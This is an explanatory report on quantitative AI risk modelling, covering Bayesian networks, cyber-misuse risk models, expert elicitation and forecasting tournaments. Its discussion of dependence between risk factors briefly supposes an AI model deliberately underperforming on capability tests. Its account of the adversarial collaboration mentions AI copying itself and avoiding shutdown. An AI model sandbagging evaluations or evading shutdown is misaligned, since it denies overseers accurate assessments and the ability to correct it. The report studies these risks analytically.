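The 5% for a large leak assumes that staff are no more likely to overlook a transfer that the monitor has missed. In a Bayesian network, an analyst can drop that assumption. The network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences, and a table of probabilities for each variable given the state of those that influence it. Here the analyst could add a variable for whether the transfer looks like routine traffic, as one in five does. The monitor misses 40% of routine-looking transfers and 2.5% of the rest, while staff overlook 90% and 40%. The overall miss rates are still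 10% and 50%, but the chance that both checks fail is

0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.4 = 8%

The analyst can also reason from effect to cause. Once the monitor has missed a transfer, the probability that the transfer looked routine rises from 20% to 80%.

Networks need many probabilities as input. A yes/no variable with three yes/no influences needs a table of eight, and one with ten influences needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

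### A method in six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) embeds pieces of fault and event trees in a Bayesian network. The method has six steps, which an invented scenario can illustrate.

The analyst first chooses scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity, the paper's categories yield 560 combinations. The team keeps those that have been common in past attacks and drops implausible ones, such as hobbyists breaking into a well-guarded defence firm. It also favours scenarios in which AI could add skill, volume or something new. The invented scenario is a common one, in which criminal groups steal data from mid-sized companies and demand payment.

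The second step is to build the chain from attack to harm. For deliberate misuse, four factors multiply:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is usually the most complicated factor, so the analyst splits it into steps that an expert could estimate. The analyst leaves out steps that help the attacker but aren't necessary, and steps whose failure is already counted in another step. The criminals here have to get into the network, reach valuable data and copy it out. All three steps are necessary, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where an attacker has alternative routes, the estimate depends on whether one attempt can use them all. Two independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 51% chance of success if the attacker can try both, but only 30% if trying one rules out the other.

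Next, the analyst estimates the baseline risk (the risk without AI) from past rates, incident reports and case studies, and has a specialist check the result. Suppose 50 groups make 20 attempts a year each. The three steps of an attempt succeed 40%, 50% and 25% of the time, so 5% of attempts succeed. That makes 50 successful attacks a year, which cost $20 million at $400,000 each.

The fourth step is to pick indicators of how much an AI model could help. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and can be run on any model. Uplift studies are more informative, but they cost more and soon go out of date. A suitable benchmark resembles the attack step, has tasks that analysts can rank by difficulty, and is hard enough that the best models still fail many of its tasks.

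To estimate uplift, the analyst then takes about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, experts estimate the attackers' chance of success with help from a model that can reliably do that task but nothing harder. They also estimate the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. The answers form a curve relating each factor to benchmark performance, so the analyst can assess a later model from its test results without convening the experts again. The table gives invented answers for one of the tasks.

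| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $500,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $67.5 million | 3.4 |

No factor rises by more than 50%, but the expected damage more than triples. A developer that looked only at the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

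The last step carries the experts' uncertainty through to the total. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a best guess, a highest plausible value and a degree of confidence in the range, and the analyst fits a probability distribution to them. For quantities with no natural ceiling, such as damage, the paper uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the values for damage are $100,000, $300,000 and $1.7 million, the mean is $500,000. An analyst who multiplied best guesses would use $300,000 and get $40.5 million a year instead of $67.5 million.

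A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. One draw might be 45 groups, 25 attempts, a 6% chance of success and $300,000 of damage, which gives a total of about $20 million. Another might be 70 groups, 40 attempts, 9% and $800,000, or about $200 million. If 1,000 of 10,000 totals exceed $150 million, the analyst reports a 10% probability that the expected annual damage exceeds that figure. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so no total combines different experts' views of the attack.

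These distributions describe uncertainty about averages and leave out the variation between attacks. Murray and colleagues warn that the method therefore probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme events cause much of the damage. Suppose that one successful attack in a thousand costs $1 billion. An expert who pictures a typical attack will leave out this rare one, even though it adds about $1 million to the average damage per success and roughly triples the annual total, to $200 million.

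### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, which range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. In between are data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. The paper measures all harm in dollars and takes its attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics.

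The team used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench contains 40 exercises of the kind used in hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team compared a world without useful AI with two levels of capability. The first was the level of the best models in October 2025, which completed a little over half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. The second was the level of a hypothetical model that could complete every task. Human specialists estimated the uplift for one scenario, and a language model simulating specialists estimated it for the other eight.

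At the October 2025 level, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it increased the most for phishing by hobbyists. Estimates were significantly higher still for the model that could do every task. The results did not show AI consistently helping weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

The team also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change. When factors multiply, the natural measure is the logarithm of each factor's ratio. By this measure, the number of groups accounts for 15% of the increase in the invented scenario, attempts for 33%, the chance of success for 33% and damage for 18%. None of the four factors dominated across the nine cyber models, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

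Expected damage fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated specialists reasoned that AI tools of that level could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that when a baseline estimate had a long tail of high values, the simulated specialists often replaced it with a narrow, symmetric range, which also lowered expected damage. For example, a baseline of $0 to $11 million with a best guess of $1 million has a mean of $2.5 million by the formula above. An expert who thinks that AI makes matters worse might give a best guess of $1.2 million and a range of $0.8 million to $1.6 million. The mean then falls to $1.2 million, so AI appears to halve the damage. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

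Other simplifications push the estimates upward. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not improve in response. In the invented scenario, a 50% chance that safeguards keep the AI out of criminals' hands would lower the expected damage from $67.5 million to about $44 million. Neglecting extreme events pushes the estimates downward, so nobody can tell whether the totals are too high or too low.

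Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, but they think the results can help people compare risks and set priorities. Much stronger models have appeared since October 2025, so the estimates for the hypothetical model may now be the more relevant ones.

### Bands and thresholds

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) put more effort into the search for scenarios and ask for less precision. Their assessors work through a list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. They then place each scenario in a band for severity and a band for likelihood, and a report card collects the results. According to Murray and colleagues, who find the resulting choice of scenarios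 "potentially overwhelming", the likelihood comes from a short chain:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Each term is conditional on the one before it, so the multiplication is valid even if the events depend on each other. But multiplying the terms also compounds their uncertainty. If the first term lies between 10% and 100% and the other two between 1% and 10%, the result lies between 0.001% and 1%. That range may accurately reflect what the assessors know, but it would not help a regulator decide whether the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

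A third design estimates the probability that a system has crossed a risk threshold. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the thresholds at which AI companies promise extra safeguards. Most of these thresholds are yes/no cut-offs for capability, described in words such as "meaningful uplift". The paper proposes a Bayesian network whose final variable is the threshold itself, with a probability for each state from "low" to "intolerable". Analysts can enter a new test result anywhere in the network and see how the final probabilities change. They can also vary each input in turn to find the one that affects those probabilities most.

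The paper sketches such a network for phishing, which includes an AI model's command of language, email filtering and whether an employee opens a malicious message. Including defences can reverse the conclusion. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which 54% of recipients clicked on a link in AI-generated emails, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If that detector screened every message, only about 1.5% of recipients would click (54% × 2.75%), compared with 12% for ordinary phishing without the detector. This assumes that the detector catches the most persuasive emails as often as clumsy ones. A network could include an arrow from persuasiveness to detection, but someone would have to measure its strength.

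When measurements are scarce, the paper suggests treating an expert's opinion as a small set of data. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of some attack step at 20% and is as confident as if they had seen ten trials. That opinion counts as 2 successes in 10 trials. If testers then record 16 successes in 40 trials, the combined estimate is 18 in 50, or 36%. As testers collect more data, the expert's opinion affects the estimate less.

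So far the network is an illustration without a real threshold estimate. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for converting AI test results into the probabilities the network needs. Both designs in this literature that use benchmarks have to rely on judgement for this step.

### Steps that succeed together

Suppose an attack requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If they are fully correlated, so that an attacker who completes one step completes them all, it succeeds 50% of the time, or sixteen times as often.

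With AI, the answer is probably somewhere in between, because a capable model helps at several steps at once. Suppose half of the attackers have a strong model and pass each step 90% of the time, while the other half have a weak one and pass each step 10% of the time. Each step still has an overall success rate of 50%, but about 30% of attacks succeed.

An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can make a chain of necessary steps look too safe, but can also overstate the risk from a set of alternative routes. If an attacker has five routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 41% if the routes are independent but only 10% if they are fully correlated.

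Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, in which Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop with 22 experts, calls the assumption of independence "rarely justified" but explains why it persists. Five factors form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors form 45. Each correlation is another number to estimate, usually without data, and the added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of including the correlations.

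In the cyber models, Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance that an attacker completes each step, given the AI's level on the benchmark and that the attacker has completed the previous step. Multiplying these conditional probabilities can give the right answer without estimating each correlation separately, but the questions are hard to answer. In the example with strong and weak models, an attacker who has passed the first step probably has the strong model, so the chance of passing the second is 82%, but an expert who remembers only the overall success rate will answer 50%.

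The four main factors can also depend on each other. For example, more criminals will attempt an attack when it becomes easier. Murray and colleagues do not model this link. Suppose the invented scenario has two equally likely versions. In one, 40 groups attack and 3% of attempts succeed. In the other, 80 groups attack and 12% succeed. The averages are still 60 groups and 7.5%, as in the table above, but the expected damage is $81 million instead of $67.5 million.

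The most far-reaching dependence between factors may come from their shared reliance on test results. If testers fail to bring out what an AI model can do, or if the model deliberately underperforms, every factor that relies on the test result will be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that in a larger set of risk models, the probability of such a failure would matter more than any other input.

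### Scenarios left out

Nine models cover a small part of the 560 combinations, which include only attacks that fit existing categories. Analysts can allow for missing causes by adding a "leak" term to a gate, much as Kaplan and Garrick added a row for "other" scenarios. Murray and colleagues set the leak term to zero for simplicity.

The total over the listed scenarios is therefore a lower bound on the risk, as participants in the workshop observed, provided that the estimates for those scenarios are not too high. A lower bound can show that the risk exceeds a limit, but not that it is acceptable. Suppose a regulator tolerates $1 billion of expected damage a year. If the listed scenarios add up to $1.5 billion, the system fails. If they add up to $500 million, the system passes only if the missing scenarios would add less than another $500 million, and the model provides no evidence about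 that.

Uplift is a ratio, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from new kinds of attack. If amateurs never sabotage a certain type of industrial plant today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. In such cases, an analyst has to estimate the number of future attacks directly.

### The price of detail

Splitting a scenario into smaller steps makes each step easier for an expert to judge and for a benchmark to match, and it lets the analyst see which step holds attackers back. But each extra estimate adds its own error. Suppose estimates of single steps are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, in either direction and independently of each other. These errors partly cancel, so the product of four estimates is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.3, and the product of sixteen by a factor of about 5. If experts who judge the whole attack at once are typically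 wrong by a factor of 3, a four-step estimate is typically more accurate than theirs, but a sixteen-step estimate is less accurate. If all the errors point the same way, the sixteen-step estimate is wrong by a factor of more than 600.

Murray and colleagues describe another way detail can mislead. Someone asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on everything she knows about past break-ins, but a model that spells out particular routes will miss some of the routes her answer takes into account. Experts who estimate narrow steps may also picture different attacks, in which case the product of their estimates corresponds to no attack that could happen.

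For these reasons, the cyber team asked experts for one probability per tactic instead of modeling specific computer networks. This kept the number of estimates manageable but made the questions harder, because an attacker may use the same tactic several times in one operation and the expert has to combine all those uses in her head. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, but they thought that combining several weak sources of evidence could at least produce estimates accurate to within an order of magnitude.

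### What rough numbers are good for

The best reason to publish such uncertain numbers is that people can find out where they disagree. Two specialists may both call a risk "significant" when one expects $20 million of damage a year and the other $200 million. If both estimate the four factors, they may discover that they agree on three and differ tenfold on the number of attempts. They can then look for data on attempts. People can also use yearly statistics to check a forecast that damage will rise tenfold, while a forecast of a "significant" rise is too vague to check.

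The workshop's participants also expected the field to need several models of the same risk. Weather forecasters average the output of several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no comparable record, so their weights would be a matter of judgement. But models can be useful even when they disagree on the total. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models with very different figures for annual damage may still rank the available safeguards in the same order.

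This can happen because halving one factor in a product halves the total, whatever the other factors are. A safeguard that halves criminals' chance of getting into a network prevents half of the damage whether the total is $20 million or $200 million. In both cases, it prevents more damage than a safeguard that cuts the number of attempts by a quarter.

The ranking is less secure when safeguards act on different scenarios. Suppose one safeguard halves the damage from phishing and another halves the damage from ransomware. In a model that puts phishing at $60 million and ransomware at $20 million, the first safeguard ranks higher because it saves $30 million and the second saves $10 million. In a model that puts ransomware at $200 million, the second ranks higher because it saves $100 million. To choose between them, a company has to know which scenario causes more damage, so it needs totals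 that are at least roughly right. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if they share a source of error. Three models that all rely on Cybench may rank a safeguard first because Cybench does not test the skill that would defeat it.

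## How reliable are the experts, forecasters and AI models who supply the numbers?

Many inputs to an AI risk model are estimates based on judgement. Tests can show which hacking exercises an AI model completes, but a person or another AI model has to estimate how many more criminals would attempt an attack with the tested model's help. Someone who knows a lot about hacking may still be bad at turning that knowledge into numbers. Analysts try to make these estimates more reliable by asking questions in ways that reduce known errors and by checking how accurate each person's past estimates were.

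### Structured questions

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The IDM trade magazine article *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* notes that this limits the pressure to conform. For example, a junior analyst can disagree with a famous professor without either knowing who the other is.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi that suits small groups working online. Each expert studies the material and gives a private answer. The experts then discuss their answers and reasons, without having to agree, and each gives a second private answer. An analyst combines the second answers mathematically. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the discussion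 serves to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking.

The four-part answers in the cyber models come from the protocol, which asks experts for a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence in the range. Someone estimating how many attacks a criminal group attempts in a year might give a low of 10, a high of 60 and a best guess of 25, with 80% confidence. The expert chooses the range first and then judges how likely it is to contain the true value. Many other methods fix the confidence level in advance and ask for a range to match, which tends to produce ranges that are too narrow. If the expert in this example were only 50% confident, the analyst would fit a much wider distribution to the same three values, with more probability on numbers above 60.

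Even a good procedure produces unreliable estimates if experts misunderstand the question. In their pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with help from AI models of various strengths. Of the twenty people invited, seven answered every question. Without AI, the probability was 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the AI models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could do the hardest exercises. The team then excluded two experts' answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that they had misread the question. Excluding them was probably right, but dropping two people from such a small group can noticeably change the average. Experts had only fifteen minutes for each exercise, including the discussion, so there was little time to notice a misunderstanding.

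### Weighting experts by their record

An analyst who has collected the answers must decide how much weight to give each one. The simplest rule is to weight them equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are questions from the experts' own field whose correct answers only the analyst knows. For example, experts might be asked how many ransomware attacks a police force recorded last year. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

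Cooke's method scores each expert on calibration and on information. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do this badly or worse through bad luck. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can catch the truth with a range from zero to a billion. The two scores multiply:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions and then estimate how many attacks a criminal group would attempt each year with help from a new AI model.

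| Expert | Truth inside the 90% range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight | Estimated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 10 | 0.68 | 0.8 | 63% | 20 |
| Ben | 7 of 10 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 36% | 40 |
| Cara | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.4% | 300 |

The calibration scores also depend on how often the truth fell above or below each expert's middle value. The combined estimate is 120 attempts with equal weights and about 28 with performance weights. Cara gives the narrowest ranges and misses the truth six times out of ten. A calibrated person would miss that often in only about one in 7,000 such tests. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score and ignore everyone below it.

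Ten questions are enough to show that Cara is poorly calibrated, but too few to tell whether Ana is better calibrated than Ben. A calibrated person would miss three or more answers about 7% of the time, so Ben may be as good as Ana and just unlucky. The seed questions also test only whether experts know the limits of their knowledge about past attacks. Cara could still be the only one of the three who understands what the new model makes possible. An analyst who has no seed questions, or does not trust them, can take the median of the three estimates, which is 40. This keeps Cara's extreme figure from skewing the result, even if the analyst has no reason to distrust her.

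### The cyber panel and its simulated colleagues

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol for their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and gave every expert equal weight. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated how AI would change one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The scenario has ten factors and the team chose five levels of AI capability, so a complete set was fifty answers per expert, each with a range and a written reason. To save effort, the team skipped steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. The experts answered on their own, met for an online workshop and then answered again.

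Estimates differed much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. This is partly because a step that succeeds 25% of the time can become at most four times as likely to succeed, while the number of attempts can rise a hundredfold. The spread also grew for quantities, but not for probabilities, as the hypothetical AI model became more capable.

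When experts disagree widely about a quantity, the highest answers strongly influence the average. If eight experts expect AI to multiply some quantity by 1.5 and a ninth expects it to multiply by 20, the average is about 3.6, a figure that none of them gave. Similarly, the panel's average total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated totals.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from everyone else's, as might be expected if they knew their views were unusual. They measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges followed the distance from the group average, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A low score suggests that the stated ranges mean different things from one expert to the next, though it does not prove that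 an expert is wrong, because the whole group may be far from the truth. Experts also made simple mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently without having looked at the baseline.

A single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated all five experts, each with a different background, for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts could be compared with human ones, their probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. Because the factors are multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

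The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the humans did. This is weak evidence of accuracy because all five personas ran on the same model and shared its knowledge and blind spots. The human experts were more uncertain about the total for more capable AI, as one would expect for systems nobody had yet seen, but the simulated experts' uncertainty showed no such pattern. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a model that could do a harder task, although their instructions said it could also do all the easier ones. An analyst can catch such contradictions without waiting for an attack. An assessor who replaces human experts with simulated ones to save money should expect a lower total, but it is still unknown whether the human or the simulated totals are closer to the truth.

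### A tournament and its results

Forecasting tournaments can build a track record, which a one-off panel cannot. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. As Hadshar describes, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with exceptional records at predicting world events) worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), research has found that superforecasters stay accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

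AI experts and superforecasters both estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the medians as 12% for the experts and 2.1% for the superforecasters. The medians for human extinction were 3% and 0.38%. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

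The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had answers by 2025. Almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Across four measures of progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Expecting slow progress would produce all four misses, so they are weaker evidence of unreliability than four independent errors would be. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. For example, they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost about half of what it did.

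Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The no-change rule, however, would give every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero. The group median was much more accurate than the typical individual, so an assessor has good reason to consult several people, even if one of them is an acknowledged authority.

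The institute also looked for a link between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk, and found none. The more accurate and the less accurate participants held much the same range of views, so assessors cannot yet use the short-run scores to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. A link may still exist, since there were only 38 questions and only some were about AI.

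### The 250-fold gap

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI risk to find out why such disagreements persist. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were domain experts suggested by members of the effective altruism movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics started at 0.10% and the concerned group at 25%, or 250 times as high.

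After eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The gap had narrowed only to a factor of about 170, and much of the movement had little to do with the debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

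The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so these numbers do not measure the disagreement in the field as a whole. In the 2022 tournament, experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of about eight. The definition of existential catastrophe was also demanding. It covered only extinction, or a collapse that kept the world population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Many events that a regulator would call catastrophic are much less severe.

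Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were also close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

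The two camps disagreed about what happens after such AI arrives: how soon it would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as with large mammals on most continents after humans appeared. The final numbers depend heavily on which starting point is chosen, and the evidence does not settle that choice.

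Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar body, would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

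The arithmetic mean of the two opening medians is about 12.6%. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate as equally bad, is 1.6%. The choice of average changes the answer by a factor of eight, and neither figure matches what anyone in the study thought. But some decisions may not need a single figure. Several sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance of such a disaster.

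### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute is running a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it launched in June 2025. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes each on the early surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers, so outsiders can examine the reasoning as well as the totals. According to the comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a blogger found an error in the way it had presented a question about how other people would later judge the pace of progress. The institute then revised its report.

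*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A catastrophe again means that at least a tenth of humanity dies. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had put the figure for 2100 at 12%. The estimate fell even though AI has since advanced faster than most of those experts expected. The most likely reason is that the institute asked different people.

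Another survey set a much lower threshold for catastrophe, which helps explain why its results look far more alarming. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continued. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study, "catastrophic" covers events such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people.

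Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a more similar threshold. Its median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts think there is a one in four chance that it happens by 2031, so the probability by that date is about 16%. Eighteen independent risks at 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. The two panels' estimates are therefore compatible only if the MIT categories overlap heavily, so that the same cyberattack would count under several of them. Otherwise, one group of experts is much more worried than the other. A risk report could support very different conclusions by citing "expert opinion" without stating how the event was defined, the date, and how the experts were recruited.

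### Does underestimating AI progress mean underestimating harm?

Forecasters have continued to make the tournament's errors about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

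Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. But few risk assessments rest on forecasts of such fast progress.

Such an error can carry over into an estimate of harm. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, for example, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's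 *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. An expert who had given both median answers and still held them should then have raised their estimate fivefold.

Experts may have good reasons not to. Someone who thinks an ability is five years away will probably picture a world with many other advances, so the 1.5% may reflect those advances as well as the test result. The test measures knowledge, but a terrorist would also need materials and practical skill. The estimate also depends on how companies and governments respond to the danger. The experts thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the annual risk would be 1.25%. If AI companies also had safeguards that users could not easily get around, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to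 screen customers and orders, they put the risk at 0.4%.

We can estimate the size of the effect for the worst catastrophes from the institute's 2026 panel. Its experts gave probabilities assuming either slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.

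| Assumption about progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster who accepted the slow and rapid figures, and thought slow progress three times as likely as rapid, would put the risk by 2030 at 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08%, or 0.31%, which is almost exactly the panel's figure. If the same forecaster became certain of rapid progress, the estimate would rise to 1%, a bit more than threefold. For 2050, it would rise from 2% to 5%. By these experts' own estimates, underestimating progress means underestimating harm by a factor of only about three, which cannot account for a 250-fold disagreement. Most of that disagreement concerns what very capable AI would do and how people would respond.

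The forecasters' better record on social effects is another reason for caution. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, even though they underestimated its abilities. Harm could lag behind capability in the same way, because criminals also need time to adopt new tools. Or it could rise suddenly, when a model first enables people to complete a step that used to stop them. Comparing some of the panel's forecasts with actual losses will help to settle this. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, and $46 billion and $70 billion respectively in 2031. If capabilities keep exceeding the forecasts while losses stay near the slow-progress figures, experts will have reason to assume a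 weaker link between capability and harm.

### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI models. Every week, each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, and the dashboard shows the median forecast. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which the institute picked for their high scores on an index of general capability.

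On 10 September, the median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are higher than the human panel's estimates, even those that assumed rapid progress. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AIRO also asks each model for an estimate that assumes AI will improve faster over the next six months than the model predicts. On that assumption, the estimate for 2030 was 1.42 times as high.

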